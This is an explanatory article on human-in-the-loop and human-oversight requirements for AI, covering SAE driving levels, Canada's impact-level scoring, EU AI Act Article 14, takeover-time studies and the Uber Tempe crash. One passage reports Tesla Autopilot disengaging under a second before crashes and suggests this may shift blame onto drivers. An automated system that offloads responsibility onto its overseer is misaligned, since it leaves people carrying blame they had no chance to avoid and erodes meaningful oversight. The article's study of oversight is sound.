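# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI: when they work as a safeguard, and where they fail, from city robotaxis to farm machines

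## What a human-in-the-loop requirement asks of a person

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must approve, supervise, assist or review an AI system. Lawmakers adopt these rules when they worry that a machine will make a harmful mistake, and they often tie them to a use's impact level, which grades how serious the harm could be. The idea is older than current AI. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) connects it to Sheridan's "supervisory control", in which an operator programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it while the computer runs the process. Such rules are now common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts more than forty US government policies that require some human oversight or involvement.

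Human-in-the-loop requirements give people very different jobs, even with the same model of car. Suppose a car with software that can steer, brake and accelerate meets an object in its lane. An owner who must watch the road while the software drives has to spot the object herself and brake, perhaps within a second or two. A safety driver has the same task while the manufacturer is still testing the software, but she does it for a living, hour after hour. If nobody sits behind the wheel, the car may stop and send its camera pictures to a remote adviser, who tells it whether to go on. An official at a road-safety agency may read the log a month later, too late to help anyone on that trip, but he may get the manufacturer to change the software in every car.

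### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the system's output takes effect only after her decision or approval. She is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. If nobody can intervene while the system runs, people are *out of the loop*.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing. If a remote adviser does nothing, a car stopped in front of an object stays there, so she is a gate for that manoeuvre. A driver is a switch, because the car keeps moving if he does nothing. A small design choice can turn one into the other. An operator is a gate if the computer waits for her approval before acting, but a switch if it acts unless she objects within ten seconds, even if the two screens look nearly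 alike.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. She has no part in the braking as it happens, although she may have set its sensitivity beforehand. The official with the log also counts as on the loop, though with a delay, because he can change later decisions but not the one he is reading about.

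Laws blur the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read that as requiring somebody in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that this describes somebody on the loop, who is prepared and able to step in, and that it may protect people better. A clerk who approves every output without reading it is in the loop but protects nobody. Crootof and colleagues define "human in the loop" more broadly, as anyone involved in a single decision made with an algorithm, including watchers, whether or not that person has any useful effect. They chose a broad definition because lawmakers regularly put people into these processes without making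 sure they can do the job. The label "human-in-the-loop requirement" therefore covers many people who are, strictly speaking, on the loop.

### What the driver must do at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Engineers have a more exact vocabulary for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the system can drive everywhere a typical driver could). The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 4.

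| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates, but recognises only some hazards | Watch the road throughout and take over at once when necessary | Nobody responds to the hazards that the system misses |
| 3 | Does all the driving, and issues a request when it needs the person to take over | Stay fit and ready to drive, without having to watch the road | Some cars can stop by themselves; the level does not guarantee it |
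| 4 | Does all the driving and reaches a safe state by itself if it cannot continue | Nothing: she is a passenger | The car reaches a safe state, usually a stop |

At each of these levels, the system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. The safe state at Level 4 is called a "minimal risk condition".

At Level 3, the person may look away from the road but must return to it when the request arrives. She must also notice some faults that may not trigger a request, such as a broken suspension part. SAE International's definition calls for a request "within sufficient time" for her to respond but doesn't specify how long that is. At Level 4, she can sleep. The car may alert her that the motorway is about to end, but if she doesn't wake, it stops safely.

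These levels describe how a feature is designed to divide the driving with the person, and SAE International presents them as technical rather than legal categories. A driver who watches a film with a Level 2 feature engaged is neglecting the driver's role, but she still has it. One car can have features at different levels, so a driver's duties can change during a trip.

SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) notes that the 2021 edition also defined terms for remote support. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, such as a new path around roadworks, while the car keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, because a human is driving.

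### Why lawmakers want a person there

Lawmakers seldom state what they want the person to achieve. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes. The most familiar is correction, which means catching the system's factual errors, countering its biases, or adjusting for circumstances outside its data, as a doctor would for a patient who refuses blood transfusions. The person may also provide resilience by taking over when the system breaks down. They may be there to give reasons for a decision, to treat those it affects with dignity, or to carry the responsibility when things go wrong. Another purpose is friction. A regulator could slow down high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade. The last three purposes are to help users deal with the system, to keep a job that automation would have taken (a "warm body" role), and simply to show that something was done.

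Human correction can help a great deal. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found errors in 93 percent of the cases handled with no human involvement and in 44 percent of those where a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the audit doesn't prove that human review caused the difference, and 44 percent is still a high error rate.

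A person who suits one of these purposes may be useless for another. To correct errors, she needs the power to change the result. To explain a decision, she needs to understand how the system reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, she only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues apply this to a self-driving truck with a human at the wheel, who might be there to correct the software, to preserve a trucking job, or to take the liability. A driver who never touches the controls could satisfy a union but not a safety regulator. Similarly, a person may be assigned to approve trades because she slows them down, but the same slowness would be dangerous in someone who has to brake.

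A late handover is the clearest case in which a person can be blamed for something she had no chance to correct. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-support system, gave up control less than one second before the first impact. No driver can do much in that time, but she was formally in control when the car hit. Crootof and colleagues suggest that Tesla may have intended this, though the timings alone are not enough to establish whether it did. They use M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, because she absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's front end absorbs a collision. *Society-in-the-Loop* makes a reasonable argument for holding somebody answerable, which is that a person who will bear the consequences of mistakes has a reason to prevent them, but this incentive helps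 only if she is also able to prevent them.

### Four conditions for reducing harm

When a human-in-the-loop requirement is meant to reduce harm, the person helps only if she notices the problem, judges it better than the system does, has the authority to act on her judgment, and acts before the harm occurs.

This working test comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and resembles published ones. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person may fairly bear responsibility for a decision if she has "power, information, judgment, and time". Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The last of these includes the will to do the job properly, which is only implicit in the four conditions. They also point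 out that the knowledge and power needed vary by context, so the same supervision can work in one place and fail in another.

The second condition, which is easy to overlook, concerns how the person compares with the machine. A person who judges worse than the system makes things worse when she overrides it. A supervisor also needs some independence from the system. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, her own sense of danger has come to follow the system's predictions, so she is likely to miss what it misses. Practice matters as well. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation often leaves people with a more demanding task while taking away the practice and engagement that would help them do it.

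In an example from SAE International's standard, a remote assistant can easily do what the requirement asks of her. A Level 4 car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. She notices the problem easily because the car has stopped and the cameras show her the cause. She can easily recognise an empty bag, which the car's software failed to do. She has the authority to send the car on. She also has time, since the car is standing still and a few more seconds of looking do little more than delay the traffic behind. Her judgment still carries some risk, because if the bag is not empty, her instruction will send the car into it.

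In a moving Level 2 car, the owner in the driver's seat has to notice the same bag without any prompt, and the time she has depends on the car's speed.

### Kinds of set-up and kinds of failure

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort set-ups by how much the person's answers can alter the result. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question, and continue with the answer. Here, the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. An order to stop does not count, because it produces no output.

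In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries to the person. It computes the same result whoever is watching, and the person can only let that result through or stop it. A route planner of this kind offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores.

In an *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the output. If the program turns an input $x$ into a question $q(x)$, and $f$ is the person's way of answering, the output is $f(q(x))$. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction. The planner now offers a fast route, an economical one and one with plenty of fuel stations, and the driver picks one.

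An *involved interaction* has more than one real query, possibly with no preset limit, and each question can depend on earlier answers (a Turing reduction). For example, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner responds with questions about dates, luggage and who is traveling with her, and may end by recommending the train.

This scheme doesn't match the division between the gate and the switch. Baum and Laux would count a manager who must sign off every decision, but can only approve or block, as in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would call the same manager a trivial monitor. Chiodo and colleagues use the idea to explain the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as a solely automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. A lender's employee who looks only at the score does nothing that a program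 couldn't do, even if the employee appears to make the final decision. But "trivial" describes only the computation, and a person who can only stop a machine may still save a life by doing so. The mathematics also ignores human limits. It treats a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions as roughly equivalent to one choice among $2^{20}$ options, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list of a million.

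Chiodo and colleagues identify five classes of failure in human-in-the-loop arrangements. The AI components can fail. The workflow can leave the person with too little time, power or support. The interface can omit or garble information she needs, and her training can fall short. She can be tired, biased, too trusting of the machine or afraid to act. Outside circumstances, such as an unreasonable law, can make an otherwise sound arrangement fail.

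The most instructive case involves no AI. When Notre-Dame caught fire in April 2019, the detector worked, but it sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, who was alone and on his third day, had to phone a guard to check. Checking required a six-minute climb, and the guard went to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, and couldn't reach him. French alarms do not alert the brigade automatically, for fear of false callouts. More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade. Human error does not explain most of what went wrong.

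In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver at the wheel. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. The safety driver, who had been looking down for roughly six seconds, got her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person takes to react. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, so the safety driver's inattention matters. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her, and Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five classes.

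They recommend that the law push companies towards endpoint actions at the least and involved interaction where possible, because each extra exchange gives the person another chance to catch a mistake. They accept that the more the person and the machine shape each other's steps, the harder it becomes to establish who caused the outcome. They also concede that involved interaction isn't better in every context, and a moving car is an obvious exception. The Uber software predicted a collision 1.5 seconds ahead, which is too little time for a back-and-forth exchange. The remote assistant with the empty bag has time for many exchanges with the car because it has already stopped.

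## Rules that require a human according to impact level

Many governments decide whether an AI system needs a human by grading how much harm the system could do. An official or a developer identifies what the system is for, then uses a questionnaire, a list or a general definition to place that use in a tier. Each tier carries duties, and in the upper tiers a person must make the final decision or at least be able to overrule the machine. This procedure establishes that a person is needed before anyone asks who that person will be or what they will see on their screen.

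### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government has required human involvement according to impact level since April 2019, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect. The directive binds federal departments that use software to make, or help make, "administrative decisions", those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as deciding who may enter the country, who receives a benefit and which drugs a company may sell. The directive does not cover spam filters. It also does not cover a program that applies a fixed age limit, because the program does not replace anyone's judgment. Nor does it apply to a car's driving software, which makes no administrative decisions.

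A department can't avoid the directive by having an official sign off at the end. Under the guide, the directive applies even when the software only writes a summary for the officer who decides. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to add a person whether or not that person improves the decision.

To find the impact level, a department fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation, such as audit trails, consultations and privacy protections, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. With $R$ for the risk score and $M$ for the mitigation score, the final score is

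$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The level depends on $S$ as a percentage of the maximum. The table below lists the tool's score ranges alongside some of the duties in the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may decide | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
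| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone | None | No approval needed |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system alone | Documentation | No approval needed |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision, with specific points for human intervention before it | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
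| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As at Level III | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a department builds software that recommends whether to approve benefit claims, and its answers to the risk questions total 92 points. That is 54 percent of the maximum, which puts the software at Level III, so an official must make every final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the software stays at Level III, but a 62nd point makes the scoring tool cut the risk score to 78.2, or 46 percent. That drops the software to Level II, where it can decide claims by itself, even though a wrong refusal would hurt a claimant just as much.

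The same thing can happen to any system with a raw score between 51 and about 58 percent. This makes sense if the level is meant to measure the risk left after precautions, but less sense if a human is required because the stakes are high.

Severity also counts for less than the name "impact level" suggests. The questions about impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and how long the effects last, carry at most 52 of the 169 points. A project with the maximum there and nothing elsewhere would score 31 percent and land at Level II. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, and the rest come from the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Real projects with grave effects will usually score points in those areas too. Still, the Canadian level is the best-documented example of an impact tier, and it includes some context as well as severity, so impact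 and context are not fully separate categories.

Departments score their own systems, and the tool's instructions tell them to pick the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about its system can therefore end up with a lower level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells outside experts to validate the answers first, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy that calls for a new assessment. Levels II and III need at least one expert, and Level IV needs at least two, who write independent reports. Level I needs none, so a project wrongly scored at Level I also avoids review by the people most likely to notice the error.

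The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still appears to depend on the impact level. The assessment tool's page, dated May 2026, still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that rise with the level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also describes a rule that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, though it cites the 2023 text.

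### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems using a list of uses rather than a score like Canada's. A system is "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or if its use is listed in an annex to the Act. The listed uses include recruitment, access to education, border control and the administration of justice. Article 14's human oversight requirements apply to all high-risk systems.

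Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

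A person on the loop is enough to satisfy Article 14. A recruiter could let the software's ranking of candidates stand most of the time, as long as she understands the ranking and can overrule it. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV would not allow that, because it requires an official to make the decision herself.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. That could remove the rule from some of the settings where a false match would do the most damage. The second reviewer also adds much less protection than the first if both look at the same blurred image beside the same high-confidence match.

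Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee any AI system in the high-risk tier. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so they can differ between systems.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act exempts self-driving cars from most of its duties, including the human oversight requirement in Article 14. The exemption applies to products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws, which require an authority to certify a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. These laws cover motor vehicles as well as agricultural and forestry vehicles such as tractors. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under them, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 14 may therefore influence the rules for a future car or tractor, but it doesn't directly require that anyone be able to oversee one, so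 any such requirement depends far more on vehicle-specific law.

Article 14 does not yet apply, even to the systems it covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Australia's top tier and the self-driving car

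Australia's government classed self-driving cars as high-risk in a June 2023 discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The paper outlined duties, including human oversight, that would increase with the level of risk. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the paper reserved "high-risk" for impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", a phrase close to Canada's description of Level IV. The paper's two examples were robots that perform surgery and AI that makes real-time decisions in self-driving cars.

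The term "real-time" shows why self-driving cars fit awkwardly in the top tier. A driving error is dangerous partly because it takes effect at once, which also leaves a person hardly any time to review it. An official can consider an immigration file overnight, so it is easy to reserve the final decision for her. Reserving every final decision about steering and braking for a human would abolish self-driving cars. Human oversight of cars therefore has to take another form, perhaps a driver who watches or an engineer who studies the logs, and the car's place in the top tier doesn't help a regulator choose between them.

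The government consulted on the paper until August 2023. Almost all submitters wanted the government to act against the harms of AI, and they broadly agreed that duties should depend on risk. Some proposed that the law require a human in the loop at critical points of AI decision-making. Industry groups mostly preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

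In its January 2024 response, the government promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, where harms can be difficult or impossible to reverse. That September it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails". The fifth would have required organisations to enable human control or intervention so that oversight was meaningful, and a voluntary standard published at the same time had a matching provision. The mandatory guardrails never became law, and in its National AI Plan of December 2025 the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators instead. The 2023 paper's treatment of self-driving cars therefore never had legal force, and it remains unknown what the human would have been required to do.

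### Why governments like tiers

The main argument for tiers is that people should take more care where more is at stake. In Canada this is an old principle of administrative law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the degree of procedural fairness the law requires depends on how significant a decision is for a person's rights and interests. Someone barred from the country has a stronger claim to a human decision than someone whose routine permit arrives a day late. Officials' time is also limited, so an agency that had to review every automated decision by hand would have less attention left for those that could do someone serious harm.

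Predictability is another advantage. Australian submissions praised the risk-based approach for giving regulatory certainty, since a business can look up its category and find its obligations. A Canadian department that completes the questionnaire at the design stage learns then whether to budget for officials to make the final decisions. Planning would be much harder if a regulator judged each arrangement on its merits once it was running.

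Tiers also save money for both businesses and the regulator. According to the submissions, they spare businesses with low-risk systems, such as those that screen parcels or optimise internal processes, from most compliance costs. The regulator can classify systems without visiting offices to watch how people use them. It can also do so before anyone has evidence about how well those people perform, which is a considerable attraction when the technology is new.

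Critics of this approach argued in the submissions that nobody can reliably predict and quantify the risks, that broad categories miss context-specific risks, and that organisations will tend to underestimate risk when they assess themselves. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score when in doubt makes the last concern hard to dismiss. There was also no agreement on what "high-risk" means, which weakens the claim that the approach is predictable, at least until a legislature defines the term.

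### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues make a different criticism, which would apply even if every system were placed in the right tier. They argue that lawmakers who worry about something an algorithm does badly often respond by adding a human to the process, without asking whether the two will work well together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers used to make of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

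A lawmaker might require an official to make the final decision on benefit claims because the software that assesses them copes badly with unusual cases, which people handle well. But the official may see two hundred claims a day, each with a recommendation already filled in, and nearly all of the recommendations are sound. She may then miss an unusual claim that she would have recognised at once without a recommendation. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human-machine system has problems of its own, which a lawmaker will not find by examining the official and the software separately.

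The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, calls human-in-the-loop rules a central element of risk-based AI regulation but notes that the human sometimes acts as a rubber stamp. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against simply adding a person to the process. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and warns that inadequate oversight could leave the people affected worse off. That could happen if an agency trusts an official to catch a system's errors and so adopts a system it would otherwise have rejected.

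Crootof and colleagues advise regulating the human-in-the-loop system as a whole, including the design of the technology, the behaviour of the people and the organisation around them. They cite railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this with some success, and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an "anti-example". They don't conclude that humans should leave the loop. They disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no side on which decisions a machine should make.

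A defender of tiers could reply that a tier can require competence and tools as well as a human's presence. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand the system and stop it. Canada's duties for Levels III and IV include training courses. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that preceded the 2025 amendments, contained further requirements. At the upper levels, staff would receive recurring training that covered technical aspects of the system. Officials would review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and could override them. At every level, departments would have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to find and correct problems.

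Requiring training and an override power is a good reply to the charge that tiers put an untrained and powerless person in front of a machine. The override power gives the official authority to act, and training should improve both their judgment and their chance of noticing a problem. The fourth condition for a person to reduce harm is enough time, but neither Canada's 2023 directive nor its 2024 draft sets a minimum time per file or a maximum number of files per official. A department could train its staff thoroughly, give them full power to override, and still assign them too many files to review carefully.

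Neither text requires a department to compare the decisions of officials who use the system with those of officials alone or the system alone. That comparison would show whether combining the two works. Override records would help, but they are easy to misread. If officials overturn three recommendations in a thousand, the software may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking its recommendations. To find out which, the department would need someone to re-decide a sample of the cases in which officials accepted the recommendation, without seeing what it was.

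## Supervising a moving vehicle from the driver's seat

The driver of a car with a Level 2 feature can't put a decision aside and return to it later, as an official with too many files can. For most of a trip the software steers and brakes competently, and she has to watch for the moment when it doesn't. If she misses that moment, the car keeps going. Long before anyone sold such a car, psychologists had good reasons to doubt that this kind of watching is easier than driving, even though it gives her less to do.

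### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of supervising automation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated these plants because they thought human operators were unreliable, but they left the operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate. This usually meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed.

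People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cites 1950 vigilance experiments that found even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and the operator is no better at that. Some managers tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but this didn't help much because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

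Taking over is difficult because operators lose practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does.

She also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from her phone has a few seconds to rebuild a similar picture, including whether the next lane is free and whether the cyclist ahead has looked round.

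Automatic controls can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so the operator sees nothing unusual until it is too late. Lane-keeping software that steadily corrects for a soft tyre would have this effect on a driver.

One of Bainbridge's arguments applies less well to cars. She calls monitoring an "impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. A driver who is watching the road can see a pedestrian directly, without having to check the software's calculations.

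Bainbridge's advice on remedies depends on how fast things go wrong. If stopping the process is simple and inexpensive, the automation should stop it. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what has happened and respond. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A Level 2 car at speed fits this scheme badly because it relies on a person to respond to failures that develop in seconds.

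*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists reading this history tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. The argument has some merit on the road, where a driver who sees a ball roll into the street may brake for a child who hasn't appeared yet. But it supports giving people work in which they can improvise more than it supports asking them to sit and wait.

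### Better software, worse supervision

A driver gets regular reminders to watch a car that makes a mistake every few miles, but if it makes only one a year, she learns that nothing happens when she looks away. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, calls the resulting lapse "automation complacency". Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail, so improving the software makes the driver worse at supervising it.

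It doesn't follow that improving the software makes the car more dangerous. Let $f$ be the number of dangerous software errors per million miles, and $c$ the share of them that the driver catches. The number that nobody catches is

$$u = f(1-c)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software makes 1,000 such errors per million miles and an alert driver catches 99 percent of them, which leaves 10. A later version makes only 10 errors, and a driver who has grown used to it catches half, which leaves 5. The car is twice as safe even though she supervises it far less well. If the later version made 100 errors instead, she would miss 50, and the car would be five times as dangerous as with the first version, despite a tenfold improvement in the software.

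Safety depends on whether the software's error rate falls faster than the driver's miss rate rises, which a test of the software alone won't measure.

In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Das and Mostafa (2026) argue that human-factor risk peaks at the middle levels of automation, Levels 2 and 3, because supervisors tire and take over late. At Levels 4 and 5, they expect the risks to shift towards infrastructure and institutions. They reviewed 101 documents and case studies of several deployments. The mechanism is plausible, but their narrative review includes no new measurements, so it can't establish how high the peak is. They also point out that most human-factors research on automated driving concerns Levels 2 and 3, so a review of that research will tend to find most of the documented problems there.

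### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover experiments, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator with her hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals while the software drives. Then a warning sounds, or something happens on the simulated road, and the researchers time how long she takes to brake, steer or press a button.

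Most of the studies tested several conditions, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand, so the collection contains 520 average takeover times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, which means that takeover time depended heavily on what the driver was doing and how urgent the situation was. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each difference between conditions from studies that compared the two directly.

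| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit, compared with less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A hands-free visual task, compared with no other task | 0.29 seconds slower |
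| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of age was inconsistent.

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time, probably because many of them saw no need to hurry. A long takeover time therefore doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded sooner.

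Participants did better with practice, which is a reason for caution in applying these averages to the road. A participant who has just done one takeover expects another. An owner whose car hasn't needed her for three months is more like a first-time participant, though even that participant knows he is in a driving experiment. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

The averages also apply better to Level 3 than to Level 2. Of the 520 conditions, 486 included a request to take over, and only 62 involved Level 2 automation. A Level 2 driver often gets no request, because the software hasn't detected the hazard. Takeover time starts when the hazard or the warning appears, so if a driver reads a message for another four seconds before she looks up, those seconds are included.

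Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some drivers in these studies may have taken much longer than the average to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread (the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82). If a change to the car adds a second to the average, it will probably add more than a second for the slowest drivers.

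Takeover times can vary widely when drivers are under no time pressure. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to monitor an automated car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take control. They studied planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, because earlier researchers had concentrated on emergencies. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, a report on the experiment in the engineering magazine Eureka, gives the simulated speed as 70 mph and the range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

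The slowest driver, who took 25.7 seconds, might have been much faster in an emergency. Still, a car that allowed ten seconds for a planned handover would not have given some of these drivers enough time, even though nothing had gone wrong. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designing for the range of times as well as the average. A Level 3 car therefore needs either to ask the driver to take over very early or to be able to stop safely when the driver doesn't respond.

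### Control before understanding

None of these times shows that the driver understood the situation. Zhang and colleagues define a takeover as complete when the driver first brakes, steers or presses the button, so a driver who grabs the wheel and swerves into an occupied lane can still have a short takeover time. Martens and Zhang say the analysis of the 129 studies measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

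Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review of eleven studies in which longer warnings went with slower but better takeovers. The reviewers considered anything under seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of seventeen studies, put an adequate warning at about ten seconds, depending partly on the driver's state and the circumstances. Both figures are more than double the average of 2.72 seconds. A manufacturer that allowed drivers only that average would give them enough time to move their hands but probably not enough to work out what to do.

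A rule that requires hands on the wheel has a related weakness. It usefully shortens the movement needed to take over, but it doesn't ensure that the driver knows what is in the next lane. Of the four conditions for reducing harm, it gives her the power to act and a little more time, but it doesn't help her notice a problem or judge what to do.

### The crash in Tempe

One evening in March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had put a trained operator behind the wheel to prevent such crashes. Because the car recorded its own data and filmed the operator, the NTSB could reconstruct how both had failed.

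| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
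| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans a way round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer left |

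The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

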